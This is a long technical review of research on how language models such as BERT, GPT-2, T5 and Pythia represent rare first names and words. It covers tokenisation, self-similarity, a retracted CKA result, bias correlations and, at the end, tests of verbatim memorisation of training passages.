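Most of the training text wasn't public, so they counted the names in reconstructions of it. For BERT they used a 2017 copy of English Wikipedia and a reproduction of BookCorpus, a collection of free online books. For GPT-2 they used OpenWebText, an imitation of its web training text, and for T5 a reconstruction of C4, a much larger web collection. They reused BERT's counts for XLNet, although XLNet's training text also included three other collections. The table gives the median count in each group.

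| Group | Names | BookCorpus | Wikipedia | OpenWebText | C4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian female | 156 | 378 | 5,660 | 1,458 | 32,257 |
| Black female | 37 | 578 | 1,566 | 1,034 | 16,843 |
| Hispanic female | 189 | 219 | 3,372 | 679 | 13,149 |
| White female | 1,621 | 1,191 | 5,968 | 2,142 | 41,710 |
| Asian male | 263 | 483 | 10,102 | 4,172 | 66,661 |
| Black male | 32 | 2,644 | 21,857 | 12,138 | 125,743 |
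| Hispanic male | 243 | 274 | 8,384 | 2,215 | 30,760 |
| White male | 1,216 | 3,074 | 28,455 | 13,593 | 163,014 |

White male names have the highest median in all four collections, and Black male names have the second highest. Black male names are well ahead of white female names, so white names aren't consistently more common than others. In OpenWebText, the median for white male names is more than six times the median for white female names.

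Parts of Wolfe and Caliskan's written summary don't match these numbers. They write that every male group has a higher median than every female group in C4, but Hispanic male names rank below white and Asian female names there. They also write that the three groups of non-white female names have the lowest medians in every collection, but in BookCorpus, Hispanic male names are rarer than Asian or Black female names.

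A name can also be rare compared with other names and still appear often in the training data. The typical Hispanic female name occurs about 13,000 times in C4, so T5 is unlikely to have been trained on it in only a handful of contexts. The counts may include other uses of the same spelling, such as Jordan the country, since Wolfe and Caliskan don't describe separating them.

### Which names have their own token

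In BERT, 61.9% of white male names have a single token, compared with 30.8% of white female names and 8.1% of Black female names. Wolfe and Caliskan measured the link between a name's frequency and whether it has a single token using Spearman's correlation, which compares two rankings. It is 1 if the orders are the same, −1 if they are opposite and 0 if they are unrelated. The correlation was .835 for BERT, .792 for XLNet, .772 for GPT-2 and .630 for T5.

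These correlations are closer to perfect than they look. Having a single token is a yes-or-no property, so most names are tied with each other and the correlation can't reach 1. If a share p of the names has a single token, the highest possible value is

maximum correlation = √(3p(1 − p))

The published proportions imply that p, the share of names with a single token, is about 40% for BERT, which limits the correlation to .85. BERT's correlation of .835 is almost that high, so nearly all names above a certain frequency are whole and nearly all names below it are split. T5's correlation is lower mainly because only about 19% of names have a single token in its vocabulary, which lowers the maximum to .69. The effects of frequency and splitting are therefore very hard to separate with these names.

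Wolfe and Caliskan write that white male names are the most often singly tokenised in every model, but their table gives .541 for Black female names in GPT-2 and .535 for white male names. With 37 Black female names, .541 would mean that 20 of them have a single token, compared with 3 in BERT, 1 in T5 and 6 in XLNet. The decimal point may be misplaced, since 2 names out of 37 would be .0541, but Wolfe and Caliskan haven't corrected the entry.

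The general pattern also appears in current tokenisers. In *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) checked how 12 tokenisers handle 497,583 first names from Florida voter records. Only 4,052 names were a single token in all 12, and 23,095 were a single token in at least one. Among 7,469 of the more common names, the share that were a single token in at least one tokeniser ranged from 12.1% for Black female names to 64.8% for white male names.

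Nayeem and Rafiei also adjusted for a name's length and its number of bearers. The odds of being a single token were still 3.36 times as high for male names as for female names, and 0.42 times as high for Black names as for white names. But they measured how common a name is by counting voters, not occurrences in training text. If books and web pages mention men disproportionately often, voter counts understate how common male names are in that text, and part of the remaining gender gap could still be a frequency effect.

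### How much a name's vector changes with the sentence

To test how models use context, Wolfe and Caliskan collected 1,000 passages from Reddit containing the name Taylor, which parents gave to 7,258 girls and 6,577 boys in 1990. They excluded full names of public figures, such as Taylor Swift. They then replaced Taylor with each of the 3,757 names, so that "I saw Taylor last week" became "I saw Latisha last week". Since every name appears in the same sentences, differences between names can't come from what people write about them.

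For each name, they recorded the contextual representation in all 1,000 sentences and calculated its self-similarity. If a name has representations w₁ to wₙ in n sentences, its self-similarity is

s = (1 / (n² − n)) × Σ cos(wᵢ, wⱼ), summed over all i ≠ j

Self-similarity is the average cosine similarity between a name's vectors in different sentences. Suppose a layer gives a common name the vectors (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8) in three sentences. The cosine similarities are 0.80, 0.60 and 0.96, so the self-similarity is 0.79. If a rare name has the vectors (1, 0), (0.96, 0.28) and (0.8, 0.6), the similarities are 0.96, 0.80 and 0.94. Its self-similarity is 0.90, which is higher because its vector changes less from sentence to sentence.

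Rarer names had higher self-similarity in all four models and in every layer that Wolfe and Caliskan tested. The correlation between frequency and self-similarity ranged from −.523 in T5's first layer to −.763 in XLNet's first layer. Names split into several tokens also had higher average self-similarity than single-token names throughout. The averages were .840 for split names and .772 for single-token names in BERT's ninth layer, and .974 and .810 in GPT-2's last layer.

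A name can have a self-similarity of .974 in GPT-2 even if its vector depends on the sentence. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, found that the vectors in most layers point in roughly the same direction, whatever the word. In GPT-2's last layer, two random words have a cosine similarity close to 1. Ethayarajh therefore subtracted the average similarity of random words from each word's self-similarity, but Wolfe and Caliskan did not. Doing so would subtract the same amount from every name in a layer, so it wouldn't change the names' ranking or the correlations with frequency.

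### The rule for telling overfitting from underfitting

Wolfe and Caliskan recognised that a name's vector could barely change from sentence to sentence because of either overfitting or underfitting. To try to tell which, they examined how far the name's contextual representations had moved from its input vector. If the representations had moved far but were still nearly the same in every sentence, they took this as a sign of overfitting, in which the model pulls the name towards the few contexts it saw in training. If the representations stayed close to the input vector, they took this as a sign that the model was relying on a general representation of the name and had underfitted it.

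They measured the distance with linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), which *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) proposed for comparing layers and networks. CKA measures how closely the similarities between examples in one layer match those in the other, rather than comparing each example's two vectors directly.

The calculation starts with two matrices, X and Y, one for each layer. Each row is an example and each column is one dimension of the vectors. After subtracting each column's average from its entries (centring), one computes

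CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

Here Xᵀ is X with its rows and columns swapped, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of all the squared entries. The result is between 0 and 1. Rotating all the vectors in a layer, or lengthening them all by the same factor, does not change it.

Wolfe and Caliskan used the 1,000 sentences as the examples in their test. They reported that rarer names had lower CKA similarity to their input vectors, with correlations between frequency and CKA of .174 to .702, except in GPT-2's first layer, where the correlation was −.299. Under their rule, the lower similarity meant that the models had overfitted the rare names. The evidence from GPT-2 was already weak because its CKA values were almost zero, averaging .004 for singly tokenised names and .001 for split ones in its seventh layer.

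### The erratum and what survives it

On 29 November 2022, Wolfe reported that the code had transposed the matrices before calculating CKA, so the calculation treated the dimensions as examples and the sentences as dimensions. Once the bug was fixed, Wolfe could not show a statistically significant correlation between name frequency and similarity to the input vector. The erratum contains no corrected coefficients.

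The bug affected only the CKA measurement. The name counts, tokenisation results and self-similarity correlations come from separate calculations and remain valid. However, the study's evidence no longer shows whether the models overfit or underfit rare names.

The null result doesn't show that the models underfitted the rare names either. Under the original rule, that conclusion requires evidence that rare names stay close to their input vectors, which failing to find a correlation doesn't provide.

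Linear CKA was also unsuited to this comparison even with the matrices the right way round. A name has the same input vector in all 1,000 sentences, so the rows of the input matrix are identical. Centring then turns the matrix into zeros, and the formula becomes zero divided by zero. Leaving out the centring doesn't help, because the input vector then cancels out of the formula. BERT and GPT-2 add information about a token's position before the first layer, so the rows can differ if the input matrix includes that information. But CKA would then depend on where the name appears in each sentence, which has little to do with the question.

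The way Wolfe and Caliskan handled split names could also distort their comparison between common and rare names. They joined the vectors of the pieces end to end, so a name in three pieces has 2,304 dimensions and a whole name has 768. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) shows that the standard version of CKA is highly sensitive to the ratio of dimensions to examples. For two unrelated matrices of random numbers with n rows and p columns, CKA is about p/(n + p). With 1,000 sentences, that is .43 for a whole name and .70 for a name in three pieces. Vectors from a real model aren't random, so these figures don't carry over directly.

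Oddly, the faulty calculation came closer to what the rule needed. If every row of the input matrix is the same vector x, and the contextual representations yᵢ have similar lengths, the transposed version reduces to roughly

score = average of cos²(yᵢ, x) / typical size of cos(yᵢ, yⱼ)

Each vector's own average is first subtracted from its entries. The numerator of this fraction measures closeness to the input vector. The denominator rises with self-similarity, so a name whose vector changes little gets a lower score even if it is just as close to its input vector. That effect seems too small to explain the original result. In BERT's ninth layer, the difference in self-similarity would lower the score of split names by about 8%, but their published average was 41% lower than that of whole names (.088 against .149).

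Rare names may therefore really end up further from their input vectors, at least in some of these models, but that wouldn't make them overfit. In these models, the "am" in Maryam would have a separate vocabulary entry from the verb "am", but it would share its input vector with the same piece inside other words, whether or not they are names. When a name is split like this, a good model should represent the piece as part of the name, which means moving its vector a long way from the input in every sentence. The 2021 rule would count this as overfitting.

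### Other reasons for high self-similarity

The pieces of a split name are always next to each other. When BERT processes Maryam, the representation of "am" can draw on "mary" in all 1,000 sentences, and vice versa. Part of each piece's context is therefore constant, which may make its vector more stable. An unsplit name has no such fixed neighbour. GPT-2 uses only the preceding text, so the first piece of a name can't draw on the second, and any such effect should appear only from the second piece onwards. Wolfe and Caliskan didn't publish separate figures for the pieces.

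Their published figures allow a rough check on how much splitting could explain. If frequency affects self-similarity only through whether the tokeniser splits the name, the correlation between frequency and self-similarity should equal the correlation between frequency and single tokenisation multiplied by the correlation between single tokenisation and self-similarity. This second correlation can't exceed √(3p(1 − p)), which limits the correlation that splitting alone could produce. The table ignores minus signs.

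| Model | Names with a single token | Correlation of frequency with single tokenisation | Limit for splitting alone | Strongest correlation of frequency with self-similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 40% | .835 | .71 | .693 |
| GPT-2 | 33% | .772 | .63 | .703 |
| T5 | 19% | .630 | .43 | .574 |
| XLNet | 38% | .792 | .66 | .763 |

In BERT, splitting could account for the whole correlation, but only if nearly every split name had higher self-similarity than nearly every whole one. In the other three models, something else must contribute. It may be frequency itself or the number of pieces, since a name in four pieces has more fixed context than a name in two. Calculating the correlation among singly tokenised names only would test for an effect of frequency itself, because those names have no pieces to serve as context, but Wolfe and Caliskan didn't report that correlation.

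The meaning of common names may also depend more on context. "Jordan" can be a first name, a surname or a country, and "Grace" and "Mark" are also ordinary words, so a model has to use the context to distinguish these meanings. "Latisha" is almost always a first name, so its representation can reasonably stay more stable. On this explanation, high self-similarity isn't a fault in the model. Ethayarajh's results for words in general suggest that the variety of contexts in which a word occurs matters for self-similarity, and common names probably occur in more varied contexts than rare ones.

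The study also doesn't directly test for overfitting. Wolfe and Caliskan assumed that a name whose vector changes less with context generalises less well, but they didn't measure how well the models predicted anything. A direct test would check whether the gap in loss between training sentences and new ones is larger for rare names than for common ones. The 1,000 Taylor sentences could serve only as the new sentences in that test.

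### Rare names and pleasant or unpleasant words

Wolfe and Caliskan also asked whether rarer names carry more bias. They put each name into the sentence "This person's name is …" and compared its contextual representation with those of pleasant words, such as might describe something people like, and of unpleasant ones. The score was

score = (average similarity to pleasant words − average similarity to unpleasant words) / standard deviation of the similarities

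The researchers used one layer per model, choosing the one whose vectors agreed best with human ratings of how pleasant words are. When a name was split into pieces, they averaged the vectors of the pieces. They calculated similar scores for career against family words, mathematics against art, and science against art. The table gives the correlations between these scores and name frequency.

| Word lists | Names tested | BERT | GPT-2 | T5 | XLNet |
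|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasant/unpleasant, 25 words each | Non-white | .492 | −.011 | .020 | −.139 |
| Pleasant/unpleasant, 8 words each | Non-white | −.021 | −.022 | .229 | .020 |
| Career/family | Female | −.553 | .065 | .063 | −.333 |
| Mathematics/art | Female | −.311 | .139 | .094 | −.199 |
| Science/art | Female | −.304 | .244 | −.080 | .164 |

The .492 correlation highlighted in the abstract means that BERT associated rarer non-white names with less pleasant words. But with the shorter word lists, BERT's correlation was close to zero (−.021). T5 showed a moderate correlation on the short lists and almost none on the long ones. XLNet showed a weak correlation in the opposite direction on the long lists, and GPT-2 showed practically none on either. If rarity in itself made names seem unpleasant, the result shouldn't depend so heavily on which pleasant and unpleasant words the researchers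 chose.

The p-value of 10⁻¹⁶⁷ that Wolfe and Caliskan give for the .492 correlation is also inconsistent with their sample size. Their data contain 920 non-white names, and a correlation of .492 across that many names would have a p-value of about 10⁻⁵⁷. The published figure would require about 2,750 names. The correlation is far too strong to be due to chance in either case, but the discrepancy leaves some doubt about which names were used to calculate it.

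The more common a female name was, the more closely BERT associated it with family rather than career. This goes against the idea that models are more biased about rare names. XLNet showed the same pattern more weakly, while GPT-2 and T5 showed hardly any relation. Wolfe and Caliskan suggest that frequent exposure to a female name in training reinforces its link with stereotypes.

None of these correlations isolates the effect of frequency. The 920 non-white names combine three racial groups and both genders, which differ in frequency and may differ in pleasantness for other reasons. The averaged vector of a split name also depends on the pieces it is split into. Without the same correlation for white names, we can't tell whether the pattern is specific to minority names. An and Rudinger later ran experiments that separate tokenisation from demographic associations.

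### Later citations and attempts to repeat the test

The abstract of Wolfe and Caliskan's paper in the ACL Anthology, the main archive for research on language processing, still includes the withdrawn correlation of .702 and the conclusion that representations of rare names "are overfit to a lower number of observed contexts". A reader who doesn't open the separate erratum would have no reason to doubt either.

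Some later papers cite the study for its other findings, not always accurately. Wei, Carvalho and Stamper (2024), in *Uncovering Name-Based Biases in Large Language Models Through Simulated Trust Game*, cite it as showing that BERT associates minority names with unpleasantness. But the .492 is a correlation with frequency among the non-white names only, so it can't show how they compare with white names. Jeoung, Diesner and Kilicoglu (2023), in *Examining the Causal Effect of First Names on Language Models*, write that less common names are more likely to be split and more associated with negative sentiment. They are right about splitting, but their claim about sentiment is too broad, since Wolfe and Caliskan tested pleasantness only for non-white names and got mixed results. Nayeem and Rafiei cite the study for the statement that models can represent rarer names "less reliably", which is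 vague enough to fit the self-similarity results. None of these descriptions repeats the conclusion about overfitting.

Jeoung and colleagues came closest to rerunning the 2021 study. They borrowed both cosine similarity and linear CKA and applied them to GPT-2, BERT and RoBERTa, a later variant of BERT. They took the 200 most common and 200 least common names in US birth records and measured how similar the representations of different names were within each layer. This could show whether a model represents rare names as interchangeable. But it doesn't compare a name's representation with its own input vector, so it can't replace the withdrawn measurement.

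Nayeem and Rafiei used CKA on 17 newer models. The method suits their data better because their examples were 7,460 different names, each with its own input vector, so the rows of the matrices weren't identical. They compared input vectors across models and found an average similarity of .694 within model families and .544 between families. This shows that related models arrange names in similar ways, but the comparison used no sentences and included only names that are single tokens in all the tokenisers concerned.

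No one appears to have published a rerun of the original test on recent models, with or without the correction. The comparison of losses would be easier now than in 2021, because the developers of Pythia and OLMo have released their training text. Researchers could find the training sentences that contain a rare name, rather than estimate the name's frequency from a reconstruction of the text.

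## Whether ordinary words show the same pattern

Wolfe and Caliskan tested only first names, so their results can't show whether models represent rare names differently from other rare words. Experiments on ordinary words suggest that they don't. In BERT, the vectors of rare words change less from sentence to sentence than those of common words, even when the rare words have nothing to do with race or gender. The cause is less certain, and most of the evidence comes from BERT, a model from 2018.

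### Common words vary most

The most frequent words in English have some of the least stable vectors. Ethayarajh measured self-similarity in BERT, GPT-2 and ELMo, and found that grammatical words such as "the", "of" and "to" had some of the lowest values in every layer. These words have few distinct meanings. Ethayarajh therefore argued that a word's vectors vary because it occurs in many different contexts, not because it has many senses.

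Grammatical words are an extreme case, though. "The" has little meaning of its own, so its vector may mostly contain information about the words around it. The study also left out words that occurred in fewer than five different contexts in its test sentences, so it is better evidence about very common words than about rare ones.

### Random words in BERT

Zhou, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Frequency-based Distortions in Contextualized Word Embeddings*, tested a much wider range of frequencies. They trained simple classifiers to identify 1,000 words each, using one contextual vector per word, and tested them on vectors for the same words in other sentences. Across 24,000 randomly chosen words, the error rate was 3% for words with 100 to 1,000 occurrences in BERT's training text and 40% for words with more than 10 million.

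A classifier with a single example of each word does better when a word's vectors are close together, so this result doesn't mean that BERT knows rare words better.

Zhou and colleagues also measured the spread directly, as the radius of the smallest sphere containing a word's vectors from ten Wikipedia sentences. Across 500 words, the radius rose with the logarithm of the word's frequency, with a correlation of .63. Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022), in *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, repeated the measurement on 39,621 words and got .62. The radius depends on straight-line distances, so the pattern isn't just a product of using cosine similarity.

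The Wikipedia sentences differed from word to word, so the common words may simply have appeared in more varied sentences. In another test, Zhou and colleagues put 500 random words into the same 30 sentences and checked whether a classifier could tell which sentence a vector came from. The error rate was 4.5% for words that occurred fewer than 1,000 times in the training text and under 0.07% for words that occurred more than 100,000 times.

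An error rate of 4.5% is low, since guessing among 30 sentences would be wrong about 97% of the time. Even a rare word's vector evidently contains plenty of information about its sentence. The classifier had learned from the vectors of BERT's mask token, which stands in for a hidden word, not from those of real words. A rare word's vector could be harder to match with its sentence because it is less like the mask token's vector, even if it contains as much information as a common word's.

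These comparisons also don't separate the effect of a word's frequency from the effect of splitting it into several tokens. BERT's vocabulary mainly covers words that occurred more than about 10,000 times, so the rare words in these tests are generally split, while the most common ones are single tokens. For a split word, Zhou and colleagues used only the first token's vector.

The classifiers nevertheless made fewer errors on split words than on whole ones, 4% compared with 17%. "Intermission" and "interwar" both begin with the token "inter", but the piece that follows changes the vector of "inter" enough for the classifiers to tell the two words apart. This supports the idea that the pieces of a split name act as a fixed part of each other's context. This fixed context could also explain some of the stability of rare words.

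### Country and city names

Place names make it easier to separate frequency from splitting, because BERT has single tokens for most countries, including some fairly rare names. Its coverage of cities is much less even. Of the cities with more than 100,000 people, 46 of 67 in the United Kingdom have their own token, compared with 2 of 92 in Nigeria, which has the world's fourth-largest population of English speakers. A British name such as Reading may also have a token because the same spelling has other uses.

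Zhou, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022), in *Richer Countries and Richer Representations*, counted the tokens in the names of 193 countries.

| Tokens in the name | Countries | Average occurrences in training text | Average GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 134 | 74,882 | $431 billion |
| 2 | 32 | 68,148 | $871 billion |
| 3 | 15 | 8,711 | $35 billion |
| 4 or more | 12 | 4,309 | $15 billion |

Average GDP is highest for two-token country names because this group includes the United States, whose name is two words. Frequency explained 38% of the variation in the number of tokens. It also correlated with GDP at .82, so a disadvantage for rare names is largely a disadvantage for poor countries.

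Zhou and colleagues then compared the 134 single-token names with each other, which rules out splitting as an explanation. The average cosine similarity was .610 among the rarest tenth of these names and .582 among the most common tenth. France had a similarity of at least 0.7 with 21 other countries, and Haiti with 59. Frequency explained 8% of the variation in a name's average similarity to the others in natural sentences, and 9% when every name appeared in the same sentences. The effect is therefore small, but it doesn't depend on the choice of test sentences. It concerns how similar different names are to each other, not how much one name's vector changes with the sentence.

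The evidence on that second question is the size of the spheres. In the 2021 study, Zhou and colleagues calculated the spheres' average radius for each region as a percentage of the North American average. They used natural sentences and then identical ones, such as "This year I want to visit …" followed by the name and a phrase about local food.

| Region | Natural sentences | Identical sentences |
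|---|---|---|
| North America | 100% | 100% |
| Middle East | 92% | 92% |
| Europe | 92% | 89% |
| Asia | 91% | 89% |
| South America | 89% | 88% |
| Oceania | 87% | 88% |
| Central America and Caribbean | 85% | 87% |
| Africa | 85% | 87% |

They concluded that the regional differences persist in identical sentences. The gap between North America and the other regions did persist, but the gap between Europe and Africa shrank from seven percentage points to two, so much of it apparently came from differences in the sentences. North America is also a very small group, with only three sovereign countries without Central America and the Caribbean.

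Zhou and colleagues also hid country names in Wikipedia sentences and had BERT fill them in. BERT was correct 42% of the time for frequent countries and 26% for rare ones. Wikipedia was part of BERT's training text, so the model had probably trained on many of these sentences. If it had overfitted the rare names, it should have completed those sentences easily. Its low accuracy on rare names fits underfitting better, although even an ideal model would favour the more common country when a sentence suited several.

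After BERT trained on 1,000 extra sentences for each of 20 randomly chosen countries, its accuracy on new sentences rose by 13% for those countries and fell by 3% for the others. But the share of its guesses that named one of the 20 also more than doubled, from 17%, so part of the improvement may come simply from guessing these countries more often.

### What could make rare words more stable

Rare words may have stable vectors because they occur in less varied contexts, either in the experiments or in the training text. The identical-sentence experiments show that variation in the test sentences can't be the whole cause, but they don't rule out variation in the training text. A common word occurs in many more kinds of sentence during training, so the model may learn to adjust its vector more. Researchers could test this by training a model on text in which two words are equally frequent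 but one occurs in more varied sentences.

The number of senses a word has also matters. For about 1,250 words, Zhou and colleagues found that frequency alone explained 48% of the variation in the radius of the spheres, the number of dictionary senses alone explained 45%, and the two together explained 58%. Frequency therefore adds 13 percentage points to what the number of senses explains, and most of the variation that either one explains is also explained by the other.

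They also compared pairs of sentences that use a word in the same sense, and the word's two vectors were still less similar for more frequent words. The number of senses is also unlikely to explain the differences between country names, because most have only one sense and Zhou and colleagues had removed several ambiguous ones, such as Chad and Jordan.

Another account concerns the lengths of the vectors, or their norms. Yamagiwa and Shimodaira (2024), in *Norm of Mean Contextualized Embeddings Determines their Variance*, start from an equation that holds for any set of vectors:

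Q = M + V

Q is the average squared length of a token's vectors, M is the squared length of their average, and V is their variance, the average squared distance from that average. Vectors that point in different directions partly cancel out when averaged, which makes M small. In the middle layers of BERT, Q is nearly the same for every token, probably because the model rescales its vectors in each layer. Since Q = M + V, a token with a small M must then have a large V. For "once", Q is 494, M is 240 and V is 254. For "winked", Q is 486, M is 405 and V is 81.

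If a token's vectors all have about the same length, its self-similarity is roughly M/Q, which gives 0.49 for "once" and 0.83 for "winked". The equation is therefore another way of describing the pattern and doesn't explain why frequent tokens have a small M. No experiment with identical sentences could rule the equation out. The trade-off is also weaker in GPT-2, where M explains at most about half of the variation in V, compared with nearly all of it in BERT and RoBERTa.

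Zhou and colleagues (2021) suggest that BERT puts more information about the sentence into the vectors of frequent words, which fits the identical-sentence results. However, *Text Rendering Strategies for Pixel Language Models* (Lotz, Salesky and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier work by Voita and colleagues suggesting that, in the upper layers, context influences the vectors of rare words more than those of frequent ones.

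Both findings could be right if context moves a rare word's vector far but in much the same direction each time, as may happen with the pieces of the name Maryam.

Undertrained input vectors could also explain the pattern, but it can occur in a model that has no vocabulary. Lotz and colleagues trained a model that processes text as a series of small images, each showing two characters. Frequent words still had the most context-specific vectors, and rare words' vectors were more similar to each other. Rare words in this model have no input vectors of their own to be undertrained, although they may contain uncommon pairs of letters.

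An earlier version of the model cut the text into images regardless of where words began, so it often turned the same word into different images. The rare words that Lotz and colleagues tested in isolation didn't cluster in the same way. Frequent reuse of the same pieces therefore seems to contribute to the pattern.

### How the layers handle rare tokens

Researchers have also looked for parts of a model that deal specifically with rare tokens. In *Distributed Specialization*, Liu, Wang and Li (2025) replaced the activity of each neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 and Pythia models with its average value, then measured how much the loss on rare tokens changed. About 1% of the neurons affected this loss much more than the general trend predicted. They found no such group for common tokens.

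Their measure ignores the direction of the change, so it doesn't show whether these neurons make rare tokens more or less probable. The neurons could be part of the model's general adjustment for word frequency. Liu and colleagues also excluded the rarest tokens because the results for those tokens were unstable.

The model doesn't seem to route rare tokens to these neurons differently from common ones. Attention transfers information between tokens, and each layer has several attention heads that do this in parallel. Liu and colleagues found a correlation of .89 between the attention patterns for rare and common tokens. Removing any single head had little effect on the neurons' activity, but removing all the heads in a layer reduced it by 45% to 50%.

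It is less clear whether the neurons form clusters. Liu and colleagues conclude that they don't, but the neurons scored higher for clustering than random ones in all five models, with a statistically significant difference in one. A follow-up, *No Clustering, No Routing* (Liu, 2025), found no significant clustering in two models. It defines rare tokens as the less frequent half in one place and as those with fewer than 100 occurrences in another, which makes the two results hard to compare. Liu also describes the findings as correlational.

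In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied whole circuits, which are sets of connections within a model that are enough to perform a particular task. In their main task, the model sees a sequence such as A B C D, then some unrelated tokens, then A B C again, and should copy the earlier sequence by predicting D. They used tokens from four frequency bands and extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights.

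Bayat Makou and colleagues found no reliable evidence that the models use a different computation for rare tokens. The circuits for rarer tokens were larger and contained different connections, but the connections found with one frequency band also worked for the others. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most bands were enough to recover at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

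A model can copy a token without representing its meaning, so this test can't show how well the model represents rare words. The range of frequencies was also limited. Each of the four bands spans a factor of about 3.5, so together they span a factor of about 150. Bayat Makou and colleagues analysed a fifth, rarer band separately because only 97 of its tokens met their criteria.

### Training rare words through similar ones

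If rare tokens get too little training, learning about them from similar words might help a model. *Mitigating Frequency Bias and Anisotropy in Language Model Pre-Training with Syntactic Smoothing* (Diehl Martinez, Goriely and colleagues, 2024) tests this by changing the loss of a model that learns to predict hidden tokens, as BERT does. Normally, the correct token gets the whole target. With syntactic smoothing, it gets 1 − α of the target, and the other tokens divide the remaining α according to how similar their grammatical uses are to those of the correct token. If the correct word is "known", rare verbs also get some of the training signal.

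The study measured the effect with pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. The model should give the grammatical sentence a higher probability, but word frequency can interfere. "Grace's piano teachers are known" is correct, but it also has an advantage over "Grace's piano teachers are replied" because "known" is more common than "replied". The study defined frequency bias as the model's accuracy when frequency most favours the correct sentence minus its accuracy when frequency most favours the incorrect one.

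| Training method | Frequency bias (percentage points) | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 9.8 | 71.4% |
| Ordinary label smoothing, α = 0.5 | 2.7 | 73.0% |
| Syntactic smoothing, α = 0.5 | −0.2 | 72.1% |
| Syntactic smoothing, α falling from 0.5 to 0 | 5.7 | 72.3% |

Syntactic smoothing removed the bias, but ordinary label smoothing, which divides α equally among the other tokens, achieved about 70% of that reduction. So most of the benefit doesn't depend on grammatical similarity. Much of the bias remained when the smoothing was phased out during training. With α fixed at 0.5, syntactic smoothing also lowered accuracy on one test of reasoning about sentences from 69.6% to 67.2%.

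The average cosine similarity between vectors of random words also fell, from .51 to .34. Diehl Martinez and colleagues didn't measure whether the vectors of rare words changed more with context, and they didn't test names.

The improvement is consistent with undertraining, since smoothing gives rare tokens more training signal. But smoothing also discourages a model from fitting its training examples too closely, so it could work by reducing overfitting. The model was small and trained on only about 10 million words, so its rare words appeared far fewer times in training than a large model's would.

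### Evidence from newer models

Almost all the measurements of how much a word's vectors vary come from BERT and models of about the same age. Zhou and colleagues found similar differences in how well RoBERTa and a multilingual version of BERT predict country names, so training RoBERTa on much more text didn't remove them. The largest model that Yamagiwa and Shimodaira tested has 355 million weights. The studies of neurons and circuits are recent, but they use GPT-2 and Pythia models with at most 2.8 billion weights.

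*FreqBLiMP* (2026) provides newer evidence about models' predictions rather than their vectors. It compares grammatical sentences containing words of different frequencies. In every base model tested (one without instruction tuning), sentences with rarer words had lower probabilities. The average log probability per word fell by 2.58 from the most frequent group to the least frequent. A good model should give rare words lower probabilities, so this result alone doesn't show that the models handle them badly.

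*Adam's Law* (2026), which is about text frequency and not the Adam training method, cites a 2024 study by Oh and colleagues that found larger models predict rare words better. That doesn't show whether the vectors for those words also vary more with context.

Most chat models, like GPT-2, use only the preceding text, so the vector for the first piece of a split name can't reflect the rest of the name, as it can in BERT. Measurements of the first piece in BERT are therefore a poor guide to how stable a rare name's vectors are in a current chat model.

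## How repeating a passage leads to verbatim memorisation

A model can represent a name poorly and still reproduce a training passage that contains it. Whether it can do so depends mostly on how often the passage is repeated in the training data, not on how often the name appears. If "Maryam" occurs a million times in the data but a particular sentence about a Maryam occurs only once, the model probably cannot recite that sentence.

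### The extraction test

The usual test for verbatim memorisation gives a model the beginning of a training passage and compares its output with the real continuation. Each part is commonly 50 tokens long, according to *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026). The model adds one token at a time, always taking the most probable one (greedy decoding). If all 50 new tokens match, the passage counts as extractable.

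In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) call a string s extractable with k tokens of context if the training text contains some k-token string p directly followed by s, and the model produces s when given p.

The test misses some of what a model has stored, because a continuation fails if it has one wrong comma or matches a different training passage with the same beginning. Carlini and colleagues found that, for passages with about 100 copies, 15.8% of the outputs matched the expected continuation, but 32.6% occurred somewhere in the training text.

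### Planted secrets

A model may complete a natural passage correctly just because it is easy to predict. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, avoided this problem by planting random secrets, or "canaries", in the training text. In one experiment they added "The random number is 281265017" to about 5 megabytes of financial news and trained a small model on it. They then ranked all the possible nine-digit numbers by the probability the model gave them, and calculated

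exposure = log₂(number of possible secrets) − log₂(rank of the planted secret)

With a billion possible numbers, the highest possible exposure is about 30. The planted number reached it, and was about 15 times as probable as the next most probable number. But the most probable first digit was 0, so greedy decoding would not have produced the planted number. A high exposure shows that the weights hold some information about the secret, but someone may need to know part of the secret to extract the rest. For that reason, *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026), which still uses this measure, tests recovery separately.

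The same small model could complete a social security number that appeared in only one sentence, when given the first two to four digits. But training went through the text several times, so the model saw that sentence several times. In a related run, exposure, a measure of how strongly the model had memorised the secret, peaked at about the time the loss on new text was lowest and then declined. The model therefore memorised the secret before it began to overfit in general, which agrees with what Tirumala and colleagues later found in larger models.

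The number of copies needed varied widely. In a translation model trained on 100,000 sentence pairs, one copy gave an exposure of about 10, and four copies were enough for complete memorisation. In Smart Compose, a Google system that suggests words while people write emails, it took 10,000 copies among about a billion training sequences to reach an exposure of 10. Both work out at one copy per 100,000 examples. The models and secrets were different, so the match may be partly a coincidence, but it suggests that a passage's share of the training text matters more than its raw count.

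### Repetition, model size and prompt length

In 2022, Carlini and colleagues applied the extraction test to GPT-Neo, a family of models with 125 million to 6 billion weights, whose training text (the Pile) is public. They sampled 1,000 passages at each of many repetition counts, from a couple of copies to about 900. The share that could be extracted rose roughly with the logarithm of the repetition count, so each doubling added a similar number of percentage points. A model ten times larger could reproduce another 19% of the sample. The largest model reproduced 33% of the passages when given 50 tokens of context and 65% when given 450.

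These percentages come from a sample with far more duplicated text than usual. In a random sample, the largest model reproduced about 7% of the continuations even with 950 tokens of context.

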